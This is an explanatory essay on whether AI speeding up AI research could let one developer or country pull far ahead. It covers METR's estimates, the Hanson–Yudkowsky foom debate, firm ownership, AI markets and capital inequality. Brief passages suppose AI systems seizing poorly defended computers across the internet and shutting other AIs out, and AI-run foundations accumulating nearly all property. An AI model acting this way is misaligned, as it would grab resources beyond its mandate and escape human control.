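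One technique is a small sample, and a human researcher asked to match a particular good paper on demand might well fail too. But the same weakness appeared in another test. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results.

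In Tadepalli's terms, invention still looks like a human task, while much of the rest of research does not. With unlimited AI for half of all research tasks, and people concentrating on the other half, a laboratory could still do about six times as much research as before. But the speed-up is limited until AI can take over the remaining half.

### How much AI already speeds up a laboratory

Companies publish various signs that AI is helping. The Decoder reported, for example, that OpenAI says token output per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so this measures how much researchers use the model, not how much more they discover.

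The best measurement so far comes from a team that METR sent to Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. The team examined internal test scores and data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

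The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Outsiders also can't check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

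Some readers took the result as a sign that runaway progress is close. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, wrote that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which gives her extrapolation some support. However, r is the parameter meant to determine whether the acceleration compounds.

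A doubled pace fits a loop below the threshold just as well. Suppose staff and computing power keep growing from outside, and the loop has a strength s, where 1 is enough for runaway growth. Progress eventually settles at

pace without the loop ÷ (1 − s)

A loop at half the necessary strength therefore doubles the pace of progress and then accelerates it no further.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of this feedback loop in September. They measured AI's ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each additional point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on how much help AI engineers report getting. That is 60% of the strength required, enough to multiply the pace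 of progress by 2.5 in the long run. They describe the figure as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and see signs that the gain per point has been rising, so the loop could cross the threshold fairly soon.

Crossing the threshold might also produce only a short burst of faster progress. AI helps most where it can check its own work, for instance in making code run faster on a given chip. If the code already runs at half the speed the chip allows, further research can at most double its speed. As the code nears that limit, the feedback loop weakens unless AI starts to help with something else.

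Faster AI research would also not necessarily mean faster economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that other industries need, and the narrow abilities could improve rapidly without the broad ones. An AI system might become superb at making AI systems more efficient but remain mediocre at running a hospital or a building site. The economy would then have nearly unlimited software, which by Jones and Tonetti's formula is worth about 2% of GDP.

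## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate: one project or the whole economy

A laboratory whose AI speeds up its own research might keep the gains for years or lose them to competitors within months. The research equation doesn't distinguish these cases, because it contains only one laboratory. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the two possibilities in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. The posts fill most of a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself until, within weeks or even hours, it is far more capable than anything else in the world.

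Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter enormously. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-written AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

### UberTool and Engelbart's team

Hanson began by imagining a firm with a set of tools that improved one another unusually quickly. People use tools to make better tools, so such bursts of improvement do happen occasionally, but they normally run out. Hanson counted at most three in human history that were big enough to permanently change the growth rate of the world economy.

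UberTool Corp asks investors for millions to carry out one of these bursts in private. It would sell a few minor patents to cover its expenses but keep the main improvements for its own toolmakers. It would emerge only when its costs were so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was the team of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help their makers build better ones. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in a single demonstration. Few people understood better where computers were going. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Their tools had not made them extraordinarily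 productive, even at improving those tools.

Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time to see a modern computer. Engelbart's team did much of the inventing, but its inventions eventually spread across the world through thousands of other firms, and most of the resulting growth went to people outside the team.

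The case has an obvious weakness as evidence about AI, because the engineers themselves stayed the same. If typing, filing and drawing took up a tenth of the team's time, tools that eliminated this work entirely would have raised its output by only 11%. Yudkowsky pointed out that people have invented writing and science but have never redesigned their own brains. An AI that could rewrite its own program would be improving the system that does the inventing.

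### What makes competitors' success unequal

Hanson then turned to ordinary firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and listed factors that make the best firms pull further ahead of the rest. His final list has 15, including some that Yudkowsky suggested.

Several factors make an early lead grow. Competitors may start with unequal resources. Winning one round may also bring money for the next, which Hanson called cumulative advantage. A leader may also seize something that is easy to take and defend but very valuable. The longer competitors work before anyone compares the results, the more the results will differ.

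The product's design also matters. Hanson called a design lumpy if its quality depends on a few crucial choices. Suppose a phone can turn out at most 10 points better or worse than average, and each design decision is a coin toss. If there is only one decision, every firm ends up 10 points above or below average. If there are a hundred independent decisions worth a tenth of a point each, the typical firm ends up only about one point from average. Much of the debate about AI was over whether intelligence is lumpy in this sense. Yudkowsky thought a handful of deep insights separated the programs of 2008 from human ability, while Hanson expected that closing the gap would take many small improvements.

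More competitors bring the leader's nearest rival closer. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of three firms leads the second by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the best of ten by 0.54. However, the best of ten is further above the average firm.

Leaks of information narrow the gap between firms most directly, because firms copy what they can find out about one another. They can copy more if they share standards and design features. Firms that buy inputs from each other also share gains, since a winner's growth benefits its suppliers. Laws that stop competitors from sharing designs or parts widen the gap.

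The remaining factors are customer demand, antitrust law and ownership. Several firms can survive if each suits a different niche, but one can take nearly the whole market if buyers respond strongly to small differences in quality or want whatever product their friends use. Antitrust law may limit how much any firm wins. Firms that own large stakes in each other may mind less if a competitor comes first, so they may be more willing to share.

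Yudkowsky agreed with all of this. He added that competitors built on different designs will vary more, and that people racing to be first to one great prize will share less than scientists who expect roughly proportional rewards. He also worried that an AI could take over all the poorly defended computers on the internet and then keep other AIs off them, whereas any number of firms can use a good design.

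The addition Yudkowsky cared about most was recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of improvement. If each improvement makes a firm 10% better at finding the next, a firm that makes one a month will be 3.1 times as good after a year, compared with 1.1 times for a firm that makes one a year. He thought that recursivity, along with cumulative advantage, explained why human brains had taken over the planet and Engelbart's team had not.

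Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools. The same example suggests that they needed to settle how quickly improvements leak, because a fast loop produces a large lead only if improvements leak slowly compared with the time one round takes. The firm with monthly rounds never leads by more than 10% if a competitor can copy each improvement within a month, but it leads by a factor of 3.1 if copying takes a year.

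### Two million years of growth

Hanson's confidence that growth would spread came partly from history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fitted equations to estimates of world output going back two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the early estimates rely on population. While most people lived close to subsistence, extra output mainly meant extra people. On his reading, the growth rate held roughly steady for a very long era, jumped to a much higher level and then held steady again. His article in IEEE Spectrum gives these rounded results:

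| Era | Output doubled about every | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times | 10 |

A further jump of between 60 and 250 times would leave the economy doubling every three months to three weeks. (The article gives a month to a week. That would follow from a doubling time of about six years for the industrial era, the figure in Hanson's preferred equation.)

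Forecasts of when this might happen have varied widely. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) told a mailing list in June that growth might jump within about 50 years to a doubling time between one month and four years. His paper on machine workers cited a more specific projection, with a median estimate of a doubling time of one to two years starting around 2025. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) called this kind of trendline the strongest argument he had heard for a dramatic change, though he thought it left a lot of uncertainty.

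World output grew by 3.5% in 2025, a rate that doubles the economy in about 20 years. US growth had not accelerated before then either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* looked for the speed-up that the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected and found that US growth passed 3.5% in only two years between 2002 and 2024: 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

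Hanson's preferred equation has also done badly. It treats the industrial era as still arriving, with a doubling time of 6.3 years once it takes over fully, and it combines the old and new eras like this:

growth = old era's weight × old rate + new era's weight × new rate

The weights are equal in 2020 and then shift slowly towards industry. With Hanson's fitted values, the world economy should grow by about 5.9% in 2026, nearly twice the 3.1% the IMF expects.

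His simpler equation, which adds the eras together, has a better record. Fitted only to data up to 1900, it would have predicted a 35-fold rise in world output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while the preferred equation would have predicted 22-fold. Hanson concluded that the method was less reliable for timing than for growth rates. Depending on which past era he took as the guide, the preferred equation put the next jump in 1976, 1996 or 2072. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), he expected it within about seventy years. The lack of a jump by 2025 is therefore only weak evidence against another one, but it is a good reason not to use this method to predict the date.

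Growth may not have come in separate jumps. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reads similar data as continuous acceleration. Each time the world economy doubled, the amount it added per year rose by a factor of 2.8 to 3.4. Steady exponential growth would only double that amount, so the percentage growth rate rose by 40% to 70% with each doubling. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one modeller who had fitted growth equations himself conceded that the ancient data are so poor that elaborate mathematics may add little to informal argument. A comment on *Phase transitions and AGI* argues that even if the eras are real, there are far too few of them to estimate the time between jumps.

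### Whether later jumps were shared more evenly

Who gained from past jumps in growth matters more to the question of locality than how large the jumps were. Hanson (2008) argued in *Outside View of Singularity* that the pioneers of each new era gained a smaller advantage over everyone else than the pioneers of the era before. The first form of life appears to have left no trace of any competitor. Farmers displaced many hunters but not all, and industry spread well beyond the country where it began.

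He gave three possible reasons. One is the number of generations the pioneers have to outbreed everyone else. At 25 years per generation, a hunting population took about 10,000 generations to double, a farming one took 36, and an industrial economy takes less than one. If a head start lasts a fixed fraction of the doubling time, later pioneers had far less time to multiply. Hanson noted that this reason depends on the length of a generation, and AI would reverse the trend because copying a program takes minutes.

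He considered the other two reasons more robust. The first is that groups can now share information. When they can't, a new idea spreads only if the people who have it displace those who don't. Once people can talk, write and trade, others can adopt the idea and survive. The second is that groups that depend on each other tend to gain together. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained a great deal on outsiders.

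The British case only partly supports Hanson, because growth spread among countries that were already closely connected and left much of the world behind. If AI developers are like the countries of Western Europe, no single firm would pull far ahead of the others, but the group as a whole might pull far ahead of everyone else.

A reader who replied to Hanson's post also doubted that the trend would continue. Farming and industrial methods are hard to hide because a competitor can look at the field or take the machine apart, but the owner of an AI can keep its code on a server and sell only its answers.

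### Why an AI's improvements might stay inside it

Yudkowsky accepted that growth spreads between countries, and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he used this to explain his own view. He wrote that the country that knows the most doesn't pull further and further ahead, even if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, because knowledge crosses borders. China was then growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3% because China could easily adopt what others had already worked out. Where little knowledge crossed, as between Europe and the Americas before Columbus, one side fell far behind.

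Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that whether growth stays local depends on how much improvements leak to others. In his December 2008 post "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky explained why he expected an AI's improvements to leak much less than a country's.

Yudkowsky started with what kind of AI would exist. He understood Hanson to expect a large population of specialised AIs that traded skills and improved together. Yudkowsky thought human skills come from a whole mind, in which many parts pass information to one another. He argued that an AI that could do biology research would need most of those parts, and could then learn many other jobs. Expecting it to do only biology, he wrote, is like expecting a global economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs.

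He then argued that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. In 2008 a programmer could buy a database of chess games but not an understanding of chess to plug into a new program. Even two copies of the same program would each form their own concept of an apple on first seeing one, and whatever they built on that concept would in effect be in different languages. Programs with different designs would have even less in common.

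The same barrier would apply to improvements in the code. Programmers and AIs can change their own programs far more easily than they can adapt those changes to someone else's. AIs clever enough to make such adaptations would already understand AI theory, and Yudkowsky thought one of them would probably have taken off by then.

Finally, he argued that people would be left behind even if AIs did share everything with each other. Nobody can upgrade a human brain, and its neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second. People would be like a country that can't adopt new technology or receive investment. An AI that thought thousands of times faster would have little reason to spend what felt like a year explaining an idea to a person. This would limit people's earnings from work, but they could still receive income from machines they owned, which is how Hanson expected them to prosper.

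Hanson's main answer was that AI designs would become more alike. Most new technologies start out in many different designs, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settle on the ones that work best. Firms that sell software also try much harder than visionary researchers to match common standards.

The underlying dispute was about method. Hanson wanted to rely on ideas that economists had already tested on many ordinary cases, and he didn't trust a theory invented for an event nobody had seen. Yudkowsky replied that old data fit many theories equally well, including ones that give opposite answers about AI. For example, chips had improved at a steady pace for decades, but human engineers had designed them all. We can't tell from that record how fast chips would have improved if the engineers themselves had run on the latest ones.

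### How the predictions have fared

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared the predictions in the book with events up to 2023 and judged that Hanson had done somewhat better overall.

Hanson was most clearly right about standard designs. Most leading AI systems now use one kind of neural network, the transformer, for text, images and speech, so a better way to train transformers can help almost every developer. Yudkowsky expected nearly the opposite from a field in which every project had its own design.

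The evidence on sharing learned content is more mixed. Developers routinely adapt trained networks to new tasks, and hobbyists can average the weights of two related image generators to make a working model. But one commenter on the essay objected that two separately trained language models still can't exchange what they know directly, and that one can only train on the other's output. Another commenter also sided with Yudkowsky, arguing that developers mostly retrain AI systems without reusing anything. Yudkowsky was therefore largely right that AI systems can't easily share what they learn, but few improvements have stayed local as a result, because developers publish papers, change jobs and imitate each other's products.

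Yudkowsky also underestimated how much computing power AI would need. He guessed that a mind about as intelligent as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. But the computing power used for the largest models doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020. This matters for locality because a program that needs a vast stock of chips depends on suppliers, investors and power companies, so it is less likely to grow unnoticed in a basement than one that needs only a clever idea.

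Human knowledge has also turned out to be important, because the most general systems learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. Since much of that writing is public, every developer starts from roughly the same base, which makes it harder for one to get far ahead. In the narrower domain of the board game Go, AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind, passed the best human players in 2017 without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as support for his view.

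Hanson had expected something similar from Cyc, a project whose staff typed in millions of facts about the world by hand. He thought other AI projects would want to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc. He was also right to expect AI before working copies of human brains, which Hanson had thought slightly more likely to come first.

Above all, today's models are general. The same model can write code, translate and discuss medicine, which fits Yudkowsky's toaster argument better than it fits the prediction of an economy of narrow specialists.

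The way they became general fits his account less well. He thought it less likely, though possible, that researchers would bring an AI up to average human ability while it contributed little to its own improvement. He thought they should not then be able to push it smoothly past the cleverest people without setting off an explosion. Progress up to 2026 has looked more like the gradual path, driven mostly by people and ever more chips. In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond average human ability, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution shows. But AI now does a growing share of the research, and METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, which could be the beginning of either man's scenario.

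### Leads, chips and secrecy

So far no developer has become UberTool. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models near the frontier in 2026, and Chinese companies publish strong models that anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that these open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and in October 2025 that they were about three months behind on average. The two estimates used different methods, so the lag may have shrunk less than they suggest.

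A lag measured this way covers only models that the public can use. If a company kept its best model for its own researchers, the measured lag could stay at three months while the real lag grew. The same lag also leaves a developer further behind in ability when progress is faster. If ability doubles every year, a developer three months behind has 84% of the leader's ability, but if it doubles every month, the developer has only 12.5%.

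Hiding the details of a released product has not protected a lead for long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that worked through problems at length before answering, and hid the raw reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as the full version of o1, and published its weights and a description of how to train it. Competitors had learned from OpenAI's product that the approach worked, which was apparently enough for them to catch up.

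Laboratories are more guarded about their internal work, as Anthropic was about the evidence behind METR's assessment. This makes sense if the most valuable improvements are now research methods, which outsiders can't study by using the finished model.

The chip trade partly supports Hanson's position and partly weakens it. Developers depend on a few suppliers, above all Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and these suppliers sell to many customers. Money from one developer's success therefore pays for factories that will also make chips for its competitors. But developers that have already succeeded can afford more chips, and governments can cut buyers off. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, an example of the legal barriers on Hanson's list. Trade would also hold the leader back less if software improvements alone could sustain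 runaway progress, because the leader could then pull ahead with chips it already owned.

For now, the cost of training discourages secrecy more than anything else does. UberTool needed millions and could fund itself with a few minor patents. An AI company needs many billions, and it raises much of that by selling access to its models or by showing investors what they can do. Either way, competitors get something to study and imitate. A company would have reason to stop selling only if its AI were worth more to its own researchers than to all its customers and it could pay for the next round of chips without the revenue from sales.

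## Firms and owners: who decides, where machines stand, and who is paid

If AI developers keep selling access to their models, most machine labour will take place inside other firms. Control of the economy could then stay widely spread, or a few headquarters could take over decisions that thousands of managers now make. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who can't pass it on. A shipper, for example, knows which lorry is about to leave half empty. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) asked whether this argument still holds once AI can record and process such knowledge.

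### Who should own the café

The model uses the property-rights theory of the firm, in which ownership matters because no contract can cover every situation. The owner of a café decides what happens in situations the contract leaves out, and keeps the café if negotiations fail. A manager who owns her café therefore has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat.

The model has two managers, two cafés and a headquarters. Each party decides how much effort to invest, and afterwards they divide the proceeds according to what each of them adds, averaged over every order in which they could have joined the business. A manager's reward for an extra hour of effort is then

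1/3 × its value when all three work together + 1/6 × its value when she works only with headquarters + 1/2 × its value when she works alone

The first term is the same whoever owns the cafés. Suppose the hour is worth $60 if she works with headquarters and $30 if she runs her café alone. If she owns it, the other two terms give her $10 + $15 = $25. If headquarters owns both cafés, she can earn nothing alone, so she loses the $15. But headquarters can now coordinate the two cafés, which multiplies the value of her hour by λ and turns the $10 into $10 × λ. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if λ is more than 2.5. In general, central ownership produces more in total if

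λ > 1 + 3α

where α is the fraction of the value that she can produce alone, here a half. It can also win below that level, because it strengthens headquarters' own incentive to invest.

To capture Hayek's point, the model adds a second asset, the manager's local knowledge, without which her café is useless to anyone. If she can't pass it on, headquarters gains nothing from holding the second café when its manager is absent, so the multiplier drops out of the middle term. She then gets $10 as an employee and $25 as an owner, while headquarters' incentive is the same either way, so local ownership is always better.

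### What AI changes

AI can turn much of this knowledge into data by learning from sales records or from transcripts of skilled people at work. Headquarters can then own the knowledge along with the café, and the test is again whether λ exceeds 1 + 3α. But independence becomes easier if a small café can buy the expertise that only a chain's head office used to have.

Headquarters also needs the capacity to use what it knows. With N cafés, of which it can handle only K at a time, the condition becomes

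λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

For a chain of 100 cafés, with α still at a half, this gives:

| Cafés headquarters can handle | λ needed for central ownership to win |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15 |
| 25 | 6 |
| 50 | 3 |
| 100 | 1.5 |

The top rows are too pessimistic about central ownership because managers in the model get no reward from working with a headquarters that owns their café but has no time for it. If they kept the ordinary $10, the top figure would fall from 15 to about 6. In both cases, more processing capacity favours central ownership.

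Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less authority for local managers. The prediction about authority follows most directly from their model. The model has only one headquarters, so it can't show how many firms an industry would have. If every chain can rent the same AI, an industry could end up with twenty centrally run chains, none of them far ahead of the others.

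### Early evidence, mostly from shops

In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to decide when each shop should mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central staff chose what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% today, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. Across the US private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

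These trends fit the model, but none of them isolates the effect of moving knowledge to headquarters. Private-equity firms have been buying small companies and merging them, and such deals rose from 43% of all buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020. The growth of firms that invest heavily in information technology fits the model more closely. It has come mainly in sales rather than staff, as one would expect if these firms were copying the same methods into every branch. Nearly all of this happened before AI could do much of a manager's job, and when Anthropic later let a model run a small shop, it failed to make a profit.

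Some decisions may stay local even with very capable AI. People still read faces better than machines do, and they handle rare cases with little data better. A rover on Mars has to act by itself because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. AI agents would also meet situations nobody had planned for, so their owners might have to give them some authority. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these reasons to weaken as AI improves, but a law that requires a human judge or pilot could stay in force even after machines become better at the job.

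### American AI in German factories

Machines can be in a different country from the one where decisions are made. In Tom Davidson's example from Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), American companies develop AI that far surpasses human experts, but most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. The quickest way to profit from the AI is to have it direct German workers, who use existing German machines to build better products such as robots. The robots are then in Germany, where they can build the next generation.

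Davidson argues that competition among AI sellers determines who keeps the gain. Suppose a factory adds €100 million of value a year without AI and €300 million with the best AI, which costs €10 million a year to run. With a weaker AI that costs the same to run, it would add €250 million.

| € million a year | One seller | A leader and a weaker rival | Several equal sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added before paying for AI | 300 | 300 | 300 |
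| Highest fee the seller can charge | 200 | 60 | 10 |
| Left for the factory | 100 | 240 | 290 |
| Seller's profit | 190 | 50 | 0 |

A single seller can take the whole gain, because the factory's only alternative is to go back to €100 million. If the rival offers its AI at cost, the factory can get €240 million without the leader, so the leader can't charge more than €60 million. The leader's profit depends on how much better its AI is than the next best.

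The robots are in Germany in all three columns, but German GDP differs. Statisticians subtract imported services when they calculate GDP, so if the AI runs in American data centres, the factory adds €100 million to German GDP in the first column and €290 million in the last. Comparing countries by their number of robots would therefore give a very different picture of who was ahead than comparing them by GDP.

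The factory's share of the gain also depends on how much competition it faces. If hundreds of factories use the same AI, they will compete with one another, and much of the gain will go to whoever buys the robots. If the factory is as hard to replace as ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, it can demand a large share even if only one company sells the AI.

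Davidson leaves open whether American companies could use their profits to buy the foreign factories. In the example, suppose €70 million of the original €100 million goes on wages, and factories sell for ten times their yearly profit. If only one company sells the AI, the German factory still earns its owners €30 million a year and costs €300 million, less than two years of the AI company's profit. If that company has a rival, the factory's yearly profit rises to €170 million and its price to €1.7 billion, or 34 years of the leading AI company's profit. Competition therefore protects the German owners, because it raises the value of their factory and lowers the AI company's profit.

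### How many sellers there are

The market at the end of 2026 looks most like the middle column. Companies now spend $177 billion a year on using AI, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive 69% of that money, up from 50%, according to Menlo figures reported in 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026). Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and relied partly on a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

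| Share of companies' spending on direct access to language models | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |

Dividing one by the sum of the squared market shares gives the number of equal-sized firms that would make a market equally concentrated. By this measure, the market has fallen from about three and a half firms to two and a half in a year.

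The weaker rivals are mostly models that anyone can download. American companies used them for 19% of the text they processed with AI, up from 11%, but they accounted for only 4% of spending because they cost $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed models. Chinese developers' models made up 89% of the spending on downloadable models.

Leading companies can't rely on an old model either. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year. GPT-3's level cost $60 per million tokens in 2021 and $0.06 in 2024. Nicolas concludes that individual models become commodities, but companies that stay ahead can still profit. The leader in the example makes its €50 million by staying ahead.

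### Where the chips are, and whose they are

AI hardware is more concentrated in one country than the factories in Davidson's example. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at around 25%. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% and that their share has been falling.

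OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known AI developers, rent almost all their computing power from cloud companies. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and all the leading developers together probably used less than half. A developer with a sudden lead would therefore have to outbid other customers for chips, and some of the chips' owners, such as Google, are also its competitors.

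An American company can build data centres abroad, so ownership figures don't show where the chips are. Visuals for Humans' *Who Owns the Future?* puts roughly 75% of AI computing power inside the United States. Most of the plants that make the chips are in other countries, so the United States depends on those countries to fill its data centres. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, with machines from ASML in the Netherlands.

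Shareholders are more widely spread than head offices. *Market Actors* values the seven largest American technology companies at $22 trillion, out of $115 trillion for all the world's listed companies. An investor in Oslo or Osaka whose fund tracks the world stock market would therefore have roughly 19% of that investment in those seven companies.

### Ownership when machines do all the work

That fund matters much more if wages shrink. In their widely discussed essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Phil Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because diminishing returns lowered the return on capital as the rich accumulated it, while wages rose. But once machines can do all the work, they argue, that check on inequality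 disappears and nearly all income goes to the machines' owners.

In the United States, the richest 1% of households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Small differences in saving would widen the gap, and would widen it faster when returns are high. If two people with equal fortunes live entirely on their returns, and one reinvests 90% while the other reinvests 50%, then after 30 years the first is 1.8 times as rich as the second at a return of 5% a year, and eight times as rich at 20%.

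Trammell and Patel expect the same between countries. Poor countries have been able to catch up because imported equipment made their plentiful labour far more productive. If labour no longer matters, that advantage disappears, and each country's income per person stays roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Oil or minerals would help some poor countries, but natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners often own them, including about half of South Africa's.

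Their view of where production will go conflicts with Davidson's. He expects it to stay where the factories and workers already are, while they think robot factories that need no workers could go almost anywhere. Both views may be right at different times. AI has to be deployed in Germany while it still needs German technicians. But if the capital stock later doubles every year, after three years seven-eighths of it will be less than three years old, and its owners could have put that new part wherever taxes were lowest. The German state could therefore tax the first wave of robots more easily than the third.

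This mobility is also why Trammell and Patel call for a worldwide, progressive tax on capital. They consider it essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme, though they admit it would slow growth and be very hard to agree on.

### Replies to Trammell and Patel

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objects that they overlooked a milder possibility. He accepts that capital's share of income could rise to 70% or 80%, but argues that it can approach 100% while human work keeps some value only if investors keep building machines forever. For that to happen, the return must always cover depreciation and the reward that savers demand for waiting. As in Hanson's model, fast progress makes this harder because machines lose value faster. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, the return has to stay above 33%.

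That hurdle is lower for the machinery and buildings that make up most of Binder's industrial economy, because they lose value much more slowly than chips. Since that economy could double in about 14 months, returns could clear Albrecht's hurdle for years, though perhaps not forever. Even his milder outcome would be drastic, because if capital's share of national income rose from 40% to 80%, the share going to people who live on wages would fall from 60% to 20%.

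Albrecht's objection to the tax is stronger. If savers insist on a fixed return after tax, a tax on capital leads them to invest in fewer machines until the return before tax rises enough to cover it. While people still work, fewer machines mean lower wages. The economist Tom Holden suggested taxing consumption instead. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving. But it would let ownership keep concentrating. The choice between the two taxes therefore depends on whether one objects only to unequal living standards or also to the power that comes with owning nearly everything.

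In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson argues that who owns the machines matters little if they can supply every material want, and that people will still pay for human company, art and performance. The first argument assumes that the owners share, because someone with no wages and no capital can't buy even very cheap food unless somebody gives them money.

Trammell took the second argument seriously enough to write a follow-up. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) gives an example in which people care far more about machine-made goods, K, than about human work, L:

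satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

When each person has one unit of human work and one unit of machine-made goods, people spend 9% of their money on human work. That share rises to 52% with five units of machine-made goods and to 99% with ten, when another machine-made good is worth almost nothing to them. So nearly all income could go to paying for human work, even though nobody needs that work to live.

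Trammell still concludes that this probably won't happen. Other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches and patented goods. Armies could absorb any amount of machinery if victory almost always went to the side that spent more. People's time is also limited, and going to a concert means giving up an evening of machine-made entertainment that may be much better. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of US GDP today, and about half of that goes to wages. The argument rests on guesses about future tastes, and he presents it as a collection of reasons of varying strength.

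In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to an assumption behind the whole discussion, that people will still own the capital and courts will still enforce their claims. If AI systems are allowed to own property and are the best investors, Trammell and Patel's own reasoning about saving and returns implies that the AI systems will end up with nearly everything. This could happen without theft or disobedience. Suppose a donor sets up a foundation to advance science, appoints AI trustees and tells them to reinvest all its income. The foundation would outgrow every family that spent part of its own income, and no person would ever receive the proceeds.

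## Late adopters: how a fixed delay becomes a large income gap

Trammell and Patel worry about who will own the machines. For a poor country it also matters when the machines arrive. As with AI developers, the same delay leaves a country further behind when the leader is growing faster. Take two countries of the same size, and suppose the follower does everything the leader does, but D years later. Its output today is what the leader's was D years ago, so

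leader's output ÷ follower's output = 2^(D ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time of output | Ratio with a two-year delay | Ratio with a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years (the world in 2026) | 1.06 | 1.35 |
| 16 years (Hanson, before the switch) | 1.09 | 1.5 |
| 18 months (Hanson, after the switch) | 2.5 | 100 |
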